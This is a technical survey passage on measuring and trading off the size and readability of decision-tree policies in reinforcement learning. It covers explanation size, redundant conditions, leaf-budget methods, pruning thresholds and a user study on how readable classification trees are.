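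The entropy H of the agent's leaf use can't exceed log₂ L, where L is the number of leaves, and it reaches that limit only if the agent uses all leaves equally. When the agent uses them unevenly, L barely constrains the expected path length. In a tree with 1,024 leaves, the expected path length could be anywhere from just above 1 to just below 1,023.

### Path length and explanation size

In the chain, the path to speed 6 has seven tests: the temperature is above 20, 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30, and not above 32. Someone who wants to know when the fan runs at speed 6 needs only the last two.

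*Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* (Souza, Cicalese and colleagues, 2022) introduced a measure that ignores repeated tests of the same feature. The explanation size of a leaf is the number of distinct features tested on its path. Every leaf in both fan trees has an explanation size of 1, whether its path has one test or seven. All the tests of one numerical feature on a path reduce to an interval with at most two end points, so a path with explanation size k reduces to at most 2k comparisons. In control tasks with few features, explanation size can be much smaller than path length. The pole-balancing task has four features, so no leaf can have an explanation size above 4, even in a tree with 1,024 leaves, whose longest path has at least 10 tests.

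Souza and colleagues illustrate the measure with two trees of the same size and similar accuracy, trained on data for diagnosing faults in electric motors. They compare the leaf in each tree that covers the most training examples, about 11,500 in both. In the tree from CART, the rule for that leaf uses three features: D11 lies between −0.11 and 0.07, D9 is above −0.01, and D10 is at most 0.03. In the tree from their own algorithm, SER-DT, the rule uses only D11, which lies between −0.01 and 0.03.

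SER-DT builds a tree from the top down, as CART does. At each node it looks for tests that leave at most half of the remaining work on either side. The work is the number of pairs of examples with different labels, multiplied by the total weight of the examples. Among these tests it picks the one with the lowest impurity, a score for how mixed the labels are in the two branches. Before comparing scores, it multiplies a test's impurity by 0.97 if the path has already tested that feature, so a new feature's impurity has to be about 3% lower than an old one's to be chosen. If no test halves the work, the algorithm uses two tests on one feature to isolate a single value.

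They compared the two methods on 20 classification datasets, with a maximum depth of 6 and ten runs on each dataset:

| Average over 20 datasets | SER-DT | CART |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test accuracy | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| Average explanation size | 2.93 | 3.97 |
| Largest explanation size | 4.69 | 5.19 |

The results vary by dataset. On the credit-card default data, the average explanation size fell from 4.29 to 1.45 with no loss of accuracy. On letter recognition, it fell from 5.50 to 3.34, but accuracy also fell, from 47.9% to 44.9%. The accuracies differed by more than one percentage point on seven datasets, and CART was more accurate on four of those.

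Souza and colleagues proved that reusing features need not make paths much longer. For any set of n examples that a tree can classify perfectly, some tree has the smallest possible worst-case explanation size and a depth of at most 2D + log₂ n, where D is the smallest depth that any tree can achieve. The proof begins with multiway tests, which split on all values of a feature at once, so that no path needs a feature twice. It then replaces each multiway test with a small binary search on that feature, much like the balanced fan tree, which leaves the explanation sizes unchanged. Placing the values with the most examples near the top of each search limits the extra depth. They also constructed datasets for which no tree is close to optimal on both measures.

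The evidence that explanation size measures readability is weaker than these results. Souza and colleagues cite a survey in which question depth influenced readers most, but that finding is about depth, not explanation size, and their own experiments involved no readers. Their averages also weight every training example equally. For a policy, the weights should be the shares p(ℓ) instead.

### Conditions that a path doesn't need

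Even if every test on a path concerns a different feature, some of the conditions may be irrelevant to the action. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, show this with a function that has the same form as the braking policy in the previous section. With two rules, the agent brakes if (a₁ and b₁) or (a₂ and b₂), and the tree has seven leaves. One path to "brake" is

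a₁ true, b₁ false, a₂ true, b₂ true.

The last two conditions are enough for the agent to brake, whatever a₁ and b₁ are. Izza and colleagues give a procedure that finds this out from the tree alone. It drops one condition at a time and checks whether the remaining ones still contradict every path that ends in a different action. Four paths end in "don't brake":

- a₁ false, a₂ false
- a₁ false, a₂ true, b₂ false
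- a₁ true, b₁ false, a₂ false
- a₁ true, b₁ false, a₂ true, b₂ false

The conditions on a₁ and b₁ can be dropped because each of these paths still conflicts with "a₂ true" or "b₂ true". Those two conditions must stay, since also dropping "a₂ true" would allow the third path, and also dropping "b₂ true" would allow the fourth. With five rules, the longest path to "brake" has ten conditions, but only two are needed.

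Cleaning up the tree doesn't solve this, because other paths need the test on a₁ even though it is irrelevant on this one. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of redundant condition. A condition is locally redundant if the rest of its own rule implies it, as "above 30" implies "above 20" in the fan's chain. It is globally redundant if other rules cover the cases it excludes. The condition "b₁ false" is globally redundant because another path also leads to "brake" when b₁ is true. Merging repeated tests into intervals removes local redundancy. Removing global redundancy requires comparing a path with the rest of the tree, and the result can depend on which conditions are dropped first. The shortened rules can also overlap, but all the rules that a state satisfies still give the same action.

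For some policies, every tree has paths with redundant conditions. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves this for a policy that acts if at least one of m conditions holds. Suppose a delivery robot waits if any of seven warnings is on and sets off if none is. Whichever warning the tree tests first, "on" leads straight to "wait" and "off" leaves the same kind of decision with six warnings. The tree is therefore a chain with eight leaves, the same shape as the fan's. But each of the seven "wait" leaves needs only one condition, and only the "set off" leaf needs all seven. Dropping the redundant conditions reduces the mean number of conditions per leaf from 4.375 to 1.75.

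In 2020, Izza and colleagues checked trees that two learning programs had built from a large collection of public classification datasets. On average, 32.1% of the paths in one program's trees had a redundant condition, compared with 46.9% in the other's. Finding these conditions took well under a second per tree on average.

Even small trees can contain redundant conditions. The 2022 paper includes four trees with only five to nine leaves each, built by algorithms that search for the best sparse tree, and between 55% and 75% of their paths contain a redundant condition. At the other extreme, one path in a tree for thyroid data has 40 tests, although five or six features are enough to explain its label. Part of that gap probably comes from repeated tests on the same features, which the program that learned the tree tends to produce.

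All these trees are classifiers, so the percentages may be different for policies. The reduced explanations also help only with explaining a decision already made. If the delivery robot is waiting and someone asks why, "warning 7 is on" is a complete answer. But someone working out by hand what the robot will do doesn't know in advance which warning will determine its action, and may have to check all seven.

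## Choosing a leaf budget: tree size against return

A decision-tree policy with fewer leaves usually gets a lower return, but how much lower depends on the task and on the method that produces the tree. Between 2019 and 2024, researchers tried to keep trees small by adding a test only when it improved the policy, penalizing the agent for each test, or capping the number of leaves. These methods all train a tree on the task itself, whereas Ringer and Tokic's more recent method distils a large tree from a neural network and then prunes it.

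### Growing a tree only when it pays

In the 2019 algorithm of Roth and colleagues, the tree starts as a single leaf. Each leaf stores an estimate of the long-run value of every action, and also estimates for a list of candidate splits, as if each split had already happened. After every step, the program computes what each candidate would add:

gain = v · (v_left · c_left + v_right · c_right)

Here v is the share of the agent's visits that reach the leaf, v_left and v_right are the shares of those visits that would go to each side, and c_left and c_right are the increases in value from choosing the best action for each side separately. Suppose 20% of visits reach a leaf, half of those would go left, and a better action there would add 10. The gain is 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1. If only 1% of visits reached the leaf, the gain would be 0.05.

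If the best gain exceeds a threshold, the program makes the split and resets the threshold to its starting value. Otherwise it multiplies the threshold by 0.9999 and carries on.

On the robot-navigation task, the settings that gave the smallest trees produced a 7-node tree, with 4 leaves, in all ten runs. Nine runs averaged a reward of −18.8 per episode, about the same as the 20-node trees from the settings tuned for reward (−18.6). The tenth run failed, with a reward of about −103.

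The length of training probably had a large effect on that size. The starting threshold was 10⁷, so a split worth 1 took about 161,000 steps. Training lasted 500,000 steps, enough for three such splits, which produce four leaves. With starting thresholds above 10⁸, the trees had too little time to grow and the reward fell below −100. The algorithm also never removes a test, so an early mistake stays in the tree.

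### Charging for tests, and why agents rarely learn that way

Topin and colleagues made building the tree part of the agent's task. At each step, the agent can either act or test a condition such as x ≤ 1, which incurs a small fixed penalty, ζ. It observes only the bounds its tests have established, not the state itself, and the bounds return to their widest values after each action. After training, a program writes out the tree, starting from the widest bounds and looking up what the agent would do there. A test becomes a node with two branches, each with narrower bounds, and an action becomes a leaf.

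The PotholeWorld task shows why shrinking a good large tree can be a bad way to get a small one. The agent drives 50 units along a three-lane road. Lane 1 gives 10% less reward per unit, while lanes 2 and 3 contain potholes that each subtract 5 points. A large tree can dodge between lanes 2 and 3 and score up to 50. A tree with very few leaves can't, so it should stay in lane 1 and score 45. But a large tree that dodges every pothole never needs lane 1, so pruning it won't produce a leaf for that lane. VIPER's shallow trees copied the dodging badly and hit potholes. Xiong and colleagues make the more general point that a small tree that has to imitate a complex teacher may use its few leaves on decisions that hardly affect the return.

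Kohler and colleagues found that training small trees directly often fails in practice, although that is a good argument for doing it. At the root, the agent sees the same bounds whatever state it is in, so the value of asking a question there is an average over many states that shifts whenever any other part of the policy changes. They showed that the agent is in effect looking for the best fixed policy without memory in a partially observable task, which is NP-hard even when the task's rules are completely known.

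They tested this on the two-by-two grid from the first section, where the best tree has one test. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, found that tree in 3% of runs across many settings. When it could see the cell and didn't have to produce a tree, it found an optimal policy in 50% of runs. Most failed runs ended in a single leaf that repeats one action forever. In a variant where the agent's actions don't affect the next state, the hidden information does no harm, and the algorithms consistently found the best tree. This is fairly strong evidence that partial observability causes the failures.

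On the pole-balancing task, the best settings Kohler and colleagues found for Topin and colleagues' approach averaged 139 out of 200, while a typical tree trained by imitation scored 185. Topin and colleagues had reported averages above 198. Topin and colleagues describe limiting a tree's depth by forbidding further questions after a set number, whereas Kohler and colleagues tried ending the episode or applying a penalty instead. This may explain part of the gap between the two groups' results.

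The penalty per test is also hard to set. In the grid experiments, each test uses up a time step in which the agent collects nothing. With ζ = 0, averaged over the four starting cells, always going right is worth 49.75 and the one-test tree 48.76. The one-test tree is best only if the agent receives a reward of roughly 0 to 1 for each test. Above that range, the agent does better to keep testing forever. Topin and colleagues avoid this problem by discounting tests separately from actions, but a user who wants 16 leaves still has to find the right penalty by trial and error.

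Kohler and colleagues recommend either imitation learning or training trees whose structure the designer limits in advance. They put Vos and Verwer's method in the second group.

### Capping the number of leaves

Vos and Verwer set the leaf budget directly. Their method starts with one leaf that takes every action with equal probability. In each round, the agent runs the current policy for 10,000 steps, and the program estimates which actions turned out better or worse than expected. It shifts the probabilities towards the better actions, then fits a new tree to the adjusted probabilities, with no more leaves than the budget allows. Since each round replaces the whole tree, a bad early test can disappear later, which is impossible in Roth and colleagues' method. After 1,500 rounds, the program returns the best tree found, with each leaf reduced to its most probable action.

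To see how far a policy can shrink, they trained trees with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 128 leaves, using both their own method and VIPER. They ran each budget six times and highlighted the best run:

| Task | Leaves for near-optimal return |
| --- | --- |
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 4 |
| FrozenLake 4×4 (cross a slippery grid with holes) | 8 |
| Pendulum (swing an arm upright and hold it) | 16 |
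| CartPoleSwingup (swing the pole up first, then balance it) | 64 or 128 |

For CartPoleSwingup, the paper's text gives 64 leaves, but its figure caption gives a minimum of 128. A shorter version by Vos and Verwer reports near-optimal return for a tree with 128 leaves. The two numbers may reflect different standards for near-optimal return, and anyone who cites this result should give both.

The best of six training runs is good evidence that a tree of a given size can perform the task, but much weaker evidence of what a single run will produce. If the runs' returns follow a bell curve, the best of six is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. A plot of a method's best runs therefore overstates its typical return most at the tree sizes where returns vary most between runs.

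Vos and Verwer's main comparison averages three runs at a budget of 16 leaves and shows how large this effect can be. On CartPole, VIPER's trees had an average return of 367, with a standard error of 121, although 4 leaves are enough to get near the maximum of 500. On Pendulum, Vos and Verwer's own method averaged −628 and VIPER averaged −207, compared with −149 for the better of the two neural networks. The claim that 16 leaves are enough for Pendulum therefore seems to rest on VIPER's best trees.

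Unlike a cap on depth, a cap on leaves also lets the tree take any shape. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) compares full trees with lopsided ones at 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests. With enough tests, the lopsided trees came closer to the neural network's reward than full trees with the same number of tests.

When the rules of the task are fully known, a program can search for the best tree of each size instead of depending on chance in training. Xiong and colleagues do this for a fixed depth, and *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) presents dtPaynt, a tool that can find the best tree of one depth before moving on to the next. Such searches are slow. In *dtControl 2+ε* (2026), Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues gave dtPaynt 20 minutes for each of 38 benchmark tasks, and it solved 15.

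### Pruning a large tree

Ringer and Tokic first distil a neural network into a tree with up to 1,024 leaves. Their main pruning method then works as follows:

1. Run the policy, and record the return and how often the agent passes through each node.
2. Pick a batch of the least visited nodes. The batch size is the square root of the tree's size, rounded down to a power of two, so it is 32 for a tree with 1,024 leaves.
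3. Remove the batch and measure the return again.
4. If the return reaches a threshold, keep the cut. If not, halve the batch and try each half separately, until only the nodes that do the damage remain.
5. Collapse redundant tests, count the visits again and repeat. When no candidates are left, retry the nodes that failed earlier, and stop when none of them can go.

The threshold for step i depends on the return of the last accepted tree, R_{i−1}, and on the return of the original tree, R_base:

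R_min,i = min( max(R_{i−1} − Δ, Φ), Γ )

Δ = δ·|R_base| is the largest drop allowed in one step, Φ = R_base − (1 − φ)·|R_base| is the floor, and Γ = R_base − Δ is a ceiling on the threshold. With a base return of 200, δ = 0.05 and φ = 0.8, the largest drop is 10, the floor is 160 and the ceiling is 190. The threshold then changes like this:

| Return of the last accepted tree | Minus Δ | Next threshold |
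| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 (original tree) | 190 | 190 |
| 192 | 182 | 182 |
| 183 | 173 | 173 |
| 174 | 164 | 164 |
| 165 | 155 | 160 (floor) |

Four cuts, each within its limit, bring the return down from 200 to 165. If a cut raised the return to 215, the ceiling would make the next threshold 190 instead of 205.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix uses a different rule. It sets the threshold to the smaller of R_base − (1 − α)·|R_base| and R_{i−1} − δ·|R_base|, where α corresponds to φ. With the same numbers, the first threshold is 160, so a single cut could lower the return by 40 points. The threshold also has no floor. After a tree with a return of 160, the next threshold is 150, and the one after that could be 140. Anyone who reproduces the method should say which of the two rules they used.

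Both versions measure the loss relative to the base return, which depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. If a designer added a bonus of 800 to every episode, the policy would be no better, but R_base would be 1,000 and Δ would rise from 10 to 50. The floor would be 800, which corresponds to a return of 0 on the old scale. The gap between the original policy and a policy that acts at random is a safer reference, because adding a constant to every return doesn't change it.

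### Why return can rise as the tree shrinks

Ringer and Tokic report the following steps, among others, for LunarLanderContinuous, in which the agent lands a simulated spacecraft. The neural network that the tree copied scored 262, with a spread of 64. Each spread is apparently the standard deviation across episodes.

| Leaves | Mean return | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
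| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 121 | 136.8 | 157.8 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |

The 32-leaf tree had a higher return than the 126-leaf tree, but return fell by 38 points with one fewer leaf. Noise could explain some of this. Given these spreads, the difference between the 126-leaf and 32-leaf trees reaches two standard errors only if each mean comes from at least 67 episodes.

The pruning may also have removed harmful branches. A distilled tree copies the network imperfectly, and a branch that copies it badly can misdirect the spacecraft until that branch is pruned. Ringer and Tokic suggest overfitting as the reason for similar gains on other tasks.

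Another reason is that each row shows one tree from a single sequence of cuts, and the tree with 126 leaves may not be the best of that size. The best achievable return can't fall as the budget grows, because a budget of 126 leaves also permits every tree with 32. If the measured return falls at a larger size, the method has failed to find a good tree at that size. A reader can correct for this by using the best return found at each size or below, but the trees with those returns then need to be tested again, since luck may have raised their scores.

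The run also fell to 58% of its starting return, so either φ was below 80% or the run had no floor. The curve starts from the distilled tree, which can already perform much worse than the network. On HalfCheetah, the tree with up to 1,024 leaves scored 5,023, while the network scored 8,898. A size-return curve doesn't show this loss unless it includes the network's score.

### What disappears with the rare branches

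The return check in Ringer and Tokic's method protects a node that matters in most episodes, even if the agent passes through it only briefly. It is almost useless for rare emergencies. Suppose a branch matters in one episode out of 500 and saves 100 points when it does. Cutting it lowers the average return by 0.2 points. The 1,024-leaf tree's returns vary so much between episodes that the mean of 1,000 test episodes has a standard error of about 3 points, so the drop is too small to detect reliably. If the test has only 100 episodes, there is an 82% chance that the emergency never comes up.

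Kinská and colleagues offer a better check for tasks whose rules are fully known. Their tool tries each possible cut at the bottom of the tree, computes the exact value of the resulting policy, and keeps the cut that loses the least value. It stops when every further cut would lose more than an allowed amount, ε. They warn that pruning by visit counts from simulation can exceed the allowed loss, as sometimes happened when they rebuilt an earlier method that relied on such counts.

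In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, with a 10% chance of sliding south at every move. A tree that gives an optimal action in every state has 33 nodes, 17 of them leaves. Leaving out states that the optimal policy never reaches, along with similar reductions, brings it down to 11 leaves without lowering the probability of success. If a loss of 0.001 in that probability is acceptable, three leaves are enough to send the robot up to the border, then right, then down. This route carries a small risk of sliding into an obstacle, which the larger trees avoid by sending the robot right earlier.

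Even an exact guarantee covers only the average return from a given starting state. If someone moves the robot to a part of the grid that the tool ignored, the guarantee doesn't apply.

Accepting a slightly lower return can also remove what a reader wants to know from the tree. In another of their examples, two stations share a communication line. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the tree has three leaves, one of which handles collisions between messages. With ε = 0.01, the tree has only two leaves, and the collision leaf is gone. The smaller tree is easier to read and almost as good on average, but it doesn't show how the controller deals with a collision.

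### A procedure for choosing the budget

A size-return curve is only useful for choosing a budget if it separates the effect of size from luck in training and testing. The following procedure does this at moderate cost:

1. Measure the return of the neural network, or of the best policy of any size, and of a policy that acts at random. Decide what share of the gap between them you are willing to lose, before you see any small trees.
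2. Choose budgets that double, such as 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 leaves.
3. Train at least ten trees for each budget with different random seeds. If the method imitates a network, train a new network each time, as Vos and Verwer did for VIPER.
4. Test every tree on new episodes. To detect a difference of d between two trees whose returns have a standard deviation of s, each tree needs about 8s²/d² episodes. For a difference of 5% in the LunarLander example, that is about 520.
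5. For each budget, report the mean, the worst and the best run, and the leaf counts after cleaning.
6. Take the smallest budget whose mean loss is acceptable, provided that the larger budgets also pass. If only one size passes, it is probably a lucky peak.
7. Pick a tree within that budget and test it again on episodes that played no part in the choice. Start some of them in rare or dangerous states, especially where the tree's action differs from that of a larger tree.

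Suppose the network scores 240, a random policy scores −180, and the acceptable loss is 5% of the gap, or 21 points. The limit is then 219. Ten runs per budget might give:

| Leaf budget | Worst run | Mean | Best run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | −40 | 95 | 150 |
| 8 | 60 | 172 | 221 |
| 16 | 131 | 223 | 236 |
| 32 | 208 | 229 | 238 |
| 64 | 214 | 232 | 239 |

Judged by mean return, 16 leaves are enough. Someone who needs only one tree could consider the best one with 8 leaves, but its score of 221 was the highest of ten and may well drop below 219 in a new test. Someone who plans to retrain the policy every month might prefer 32 leaves, because a run with 16 leaves can score as low as 131.

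Going from 32 leaves to 16 lowers the return by 6 points here, or about 0.4 per leaf. Whether the smaller tree is worth that loss depends on how much better people understand it, which the curve doesn't measure. Someone has to choose α in the formula J − α·L, and the evidence for that choice has to come from experiments with readers, which cover only a limited range of tree sizes. Kinská and colleagues call a tree explainable if it has at most 15 nodes, or 8 leaves, but they didn't test this limit on readers. Vos and Verwer say that their CartPoleSwingup tree, trained with a budget of 32 leaves, might be too large to interpret completely, but they could explain two of its three main parts together because one mirrors the other.

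Pruning can also reduce return without making the policy easier to understand. In Ringer and Tokic's LunarLander run, pruning from 1,024 leaves to 654 lowered return by 17.5 points, but hardly anyone who couldn't take in 1,024 rules will manage with 654.

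## What readers of classification trees found hard

Papers on tree policies cite experiments with readers of classification trees, not of policies. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) surveyed 69 people in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* Cichocki cites the results to justify counting leaves, and Souza and colleagues cite them for the importance of question depth, which is the depth of the deepest leaf a reader needs to answer a question. Both readings are fair, because the survey asked people to judge whole trees and also to answer questions about parts of them, and size mattered much more for the whole-tree judgments.

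### The survey

The trees sort animals into seven classes, using features such as whether the animal gives milk or has a backbone. They come from a public dataset of 101 animals, which the researchers chose because it takes only elementary biology to follow. This is their basic tree, with seven leaves:

```
if milk:           mammal
elif feathers:     bird
elif fins:         fish
elif backbone:
    if aquatic:    amphibian
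    else:          reptile
else:
    if airborne:   insect
    else:          mollusc
```

Respondents mostly saw the trees as drawings with coloured pie charts at the nodes. They answered 98 questions in six tasks:

| Task | What the respondent did | Questions | Mean time | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classify | Found the class of an animal from a table of ten features | 30 | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
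| Explain | Said which features would have to change, and which stay the same, to put the animal in another class | 18 | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Validate | Checked a statement about a class against the tree | 23 | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Discover | Found a property that is unusual for a class | 8 | 25.9 s | 72.8% |
| Rate | Rated how comprehensible a tree is | 11 | – | – |
| Compare | Judged which of two trees is more comprehensible | 8 | – | – |

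An "explain" question might be what would turn a fish into an amphibian. In the tree above, "fins" has to change, while "milk", "feathers", "backbone" and "aquatic" have to stay as they are. The other features are irrelevant. For the "discover" task, the researchers built trees that show how many animals of a class reach each node. If 17 birds go down the "airborne" branch and 3 go down the other, not flying is the unusual property.

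Of the 69 people, 52 did all six tasks and 17 did only the classify task. The 52 were 26 computing students, 19 data mining experts and 7 other IT specialists, so all of them were familiar with computers. Even so, on the hardest task the experts got 89% of the answers right, while the students got 64%.

### Ratings of whole trees

In the rate task, people gave each of 11 trees a score from 1 (very easy to comprehend) to 5 (very difficult). These trees had 3 to 10 leaves. (The paper's conclusion gives the range as 3 to 11, but the only tree with 11 leaves seems to be one from the discover task.) The average scores rose almost in a straight line with the leaf count:

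| Property of the tree | Correlation with average difficulty rating | Correlation with leaf count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of leaves | 0.97 | 1 |
| Number of nodes | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Depth | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Branching factor (branches per test) | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The last column helps to explain the middle one. It follows from the dimensions of the 11 trees, which *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014) lists in its report on a pilot with 18 people. If depth had no effect on readers, and deep trees got worse ratings only because they tend to have more leaves, the correlation between depth and ratings should be about 0.97 × 0.61 = 0.59. The actual figure is 0.57. The same calculation gives 0.89 for nodes and 0.16 for branching factor, also very close to the survey's results. The ratings therefore show no sign that any of these properties matters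 once the leaf count is known.

That is a strong result for leaf count, but it depends on how the rating scale defined "comprehensible". Respondents could rate a tree very easy only if they could use it on first reading, remember it easily and explain it to someone else without looking at the picture, and very difficult only if they needed the picture to use it at all. This is close to Lipton's idea of taking in the entire model at once. A tree with ten leaves has ten rules to remember, so it would be surprising if people had found it easier to memorize than one with four.

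Memorizing a tree is much harder than using it. *Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers* (2018) includes a user study in which people sorted database records into categories using rules from a decision tree. On one measure, their accuracy was good while they could see the rules but dropped significantly when they had to work from memory. The paper suggests that people soon realized that spending more time memorizing the rules wouldn't help. The 0.97 therefore matters less to someone who will always have the tree on screen than to someone who has to remember the policy, as an operator supervising a machine might.

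The exact correlation is also statistically uncertain. The survey used only eleven trees, which are variations on a few designs. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.89 to 0.99. The trees have only five different leaf counts (3, 4, 7, 9 and 10), so the survey provides little evidence on whether one leaf more or less makes a difference.

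The correlation is with average ratings, which hide disagreements between people. Individual scores were generally within one point of the average. In the pilot, the averages for the easiest and hardest trees were 1.44 and 3.83, so one point is a large part of the range. Leaf count predicts very well which tree a group will find harder, but it predicts less well how hard any one person will find a tree.

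### Questions about part of a tree

In the first four tasks, Piltaver and colleagues measured how long people took, whether they were right, and how difficult they found each question. To separate the effects of question depth, leaf count and branching factor, the researchers compared the same person's results on questions that differed by one step in one of these and were the same in the other two.

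Question depth had the strongest effect. In the classify task, people took significantly longer to answer deeper questions in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated them significantly more difficult in 16 of 18. Depth did not affect accuracy in this task, because almost everyone classified the animal correctly. In the other three tasks, people made more mistakes on deeper questions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

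More leaves also made questions slower and harder to answer, but only if the question wasn't trivial, and the statistical evidence for this was generally weaker. If the answer was near the root, the rest of the tree didn't matter. In the pilot, the correlations between question depth and people's performance (0.61 to 0.94 across the tasks) were already generally higher than those between leaf count and answer time (0.42 to 0.66).

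The explain task probably exaggerates the effect of question depth, because the number of mouse clicks needed for an answer equals the question depth. Piltaver and colleagues estimated in the pilot that each menu choice takes 1 to 2.5 seconds, so a question at depth 5 takes 4 to 10 seconds longer than one at depth 1 even if the reader thinks no harder about it. The classify and validate tasks don't have this problem, since they need only one selection per question.

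The other problem is that the deeper leaves tend to be less familiar animals. In all four of the binary trees that people rated, the leaf at depth 1 is "mammal", while insects, molluscs and reptiles are mostly far down. A respondent who sees a table with hair, milk and four legs can answer "mammal" without looking at the tree, so some of the extra time at greater depths may come from unfamiliarity with the animals. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because reading seven tests has to take longer than reading one, but a survey with made-up labels would give a cleaner estimate of the effect of depth.

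### Why both findings hold

A simple way to reconcile the ratings with the task results is to count the tests a reader has to look at. To find the action or class at one leaf, that is the path length. To take in the whole tree, it is all the tests, which in a binary tree is L − 1. For the four binary trees in the rate task, the numbers are:

| Leaves | Tests to recognize a mammal | Tests to reach the deepest leaf | Tests in the whole tree |
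| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 7 | 9 |

Recognizing a mammal takes one test in every tree, so leaf count can't make much difference to that task. Explaining the tree to someone else takes between two and nine tests, and leaf count determines exactly how many.

Piltaver and colleagues give a similar explanation for their finding that the gap between the effects of question depth and leaf count was smaller in the validate and discover tasks. They suggest that those tasks require people to look at more of the tree than a single path. They also conclude that leaf count matters more in the discover task than in the other three. That makes sense, but the evidence is weak, because the discover task had eight questions about four trees and the effect of leaf count in it was not statistically significant.

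Question depth is also an incomplete measure of the work a question takes. Two questions about the seven-leaf tree can both have a question depth of 5 even though one requires following a single path and the other requires checking every leaf. "Which class is this animal, with no milk, feathers, fins or backbone, that flies?" takes five tests. "Which classes can contain aquatic animals?" takes all six, and the reader also has to notice that the tree never tests "aquatic" on the way to five of its leaves, including "fish". Counting the tests a reader must look at would distinguish these questions better than depth does, but the survey didn't try this measure.

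Many questions about a policy take more reading than looking up one action but less than reading the whole tree. To find out whether the agent ever accelerates towards an obstacle, a safety reviewer can skip any branch that rules out an obstacle, but has to check all the others. The leaf count is a good guide to the work involved if most of the tree is about obstacles, but overstates it if obstacles appear only in one small branch near the root.

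The survey can be cited in support of leaf count or as evidence that question depth matters more, as long as the citation specifies whether it is about reading a whole tree or looking up individual decisions. Question depth is the most important parameter according to the abstract, but the number of leaves is a valid metric for trees of modest complexity according to the results section. A paper that limits its trees to eight leaves "for interpretability" can cite the results section if people will read the whole policy. If they will only look up individual decisions, the survey supports short paths to the leaves they look up most.

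### Comparing trees side by side

In the compare task, people saw two trees side by side and said which was more comprehensible. A score of 3 means one tree is much more comprehensible than the other, 0 means they are equal, and negative scores mean the preference is reversed.

| Preferred tree | Alternative | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drawn by the program Orange | Plain text | 2.31 |
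| 4 leaves | 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names | Meaningless names | 1.54 |
| Drawn by Orange | Drawn by the program Weka | 1.1 |
| Shallow branches on the left | Random layout | 0.56 |

A tree with nine leaves and a depth of 2 against one with nine leaves and a depth of 4 scored only 0.15.

Over 90% of people preferred a tree with four leaves to one with ten. Drawing the tree instead of printing it as indented text made an even bigger difference, and replacing names like "Attribute 12" with "milk" had about four-fifths the effect of removing six leaves. Each of these scores comes from a single question, so their order is more reliable than their ratios. Still, they suggest that a researcher who prunes a policy from ten leaves to eight, then prints it as text with features called x₀ to x₇, would have helped readers more by drawing the tree and giving the features meaningful names.

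The score for depth seems inconsistent with the results on question depth, which suggest that a deeper tree should be harder to read. The average of 0.15 partly hides disagreement, since about a third of people saw no difference and the 29% who saw more than a slight one were split roughly equally between the two trees. The shapes of the trees offer a further explanation. Each test has three branches. In the shallow tree, classifying any animal takes 2 tests. In the deep one, the 61 mammals and birds need 1 test, 18 other animals need 2, 10 need 3 and 12 need 4, an average of 175/101 = 1.73. The deeper tree is quicker for a typical animal because it is deep only for the rare ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show that readers are indifferent to long paths in general.

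People disagreed in the same way about branching. When comparing a binary tree with one that had three branches per test and almost the same number of leaves, 42% saw little or no difference. The rest had stronger preferences, split evenly between the two trees. The trees would tie on a single "interpretability" score, even though most readers would have been better off with one or the other.

Piltaver and colleagues found that people took longer and made more mistakes when a statement they had to check contained a negation. This effect was larger than those of question depth, leaf count and branching factor, and they recommend avoiding negated statements wherever possible. In a tree with yes-or-no tests, every "no" branch is a negation, so renaming features may help. For example, "gap is closing" and "gap is steady" are easier to read than "gap is closing" and "not (gap is closing)".

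### Two metrics that weight the leaves

Since the importance of a leaf depends on what the reader wants to know, Piltaver and colleagues proposed two metrics that give each leaf ℓ a weight w(ℓ):

c₁ = Σ w(ℓ) · d(ℓ)

c₂ = Σ w(ℓ) · (sum of the branching factors of the tests on the path to ℓ)

Here d(ℓ) is the path length. With every weight set to 1, c₁ is the sum of all the path lengths. The seven-leaf tree has path lengths of 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5 and 5, so c₁ = 26. Each test has two branches, so c₂ = 52. The survey also used versions of this tree with three and four branches per test. The larger tests shorten the paths, so c₁ falls from 26 to 15 and then to 11. But c₂ also accounts for the extra options to read in each test, so it falls only from 52 to 45 and then to 44.

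With weights of 1, the correlation with the average difficulty ratings was 0.74 for c₁ and 0.90 for c₂. When each leaf's weight was instead the share of training examples that reach it, the correlation for c₂ rose to 0.94. All of these are lower than the 0.97 for counting leaves. Unlike a leaf count, however, the metrics let someone choose the weights, for instance to give more weight to the leaves where a car brakes. If each leaf's weight is the share of the policy's decisions made at that leaf, c₁ is the policy's expected path length.

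However, the ratings are a poor test of these metrics. Across the 11 trees, the unweighted c₂ has a correlation of 0.97 with leaf count, so it was unlikely to do badly. For binary trees, c₂ is always twice c₁, so the two give the same ranking. The four binary trees in the survey rank in the same order by c₁ (5, 9, 26 and 48), leaf count (3, 4, 7 and 10) and depth (2, 3, 5 and 7).

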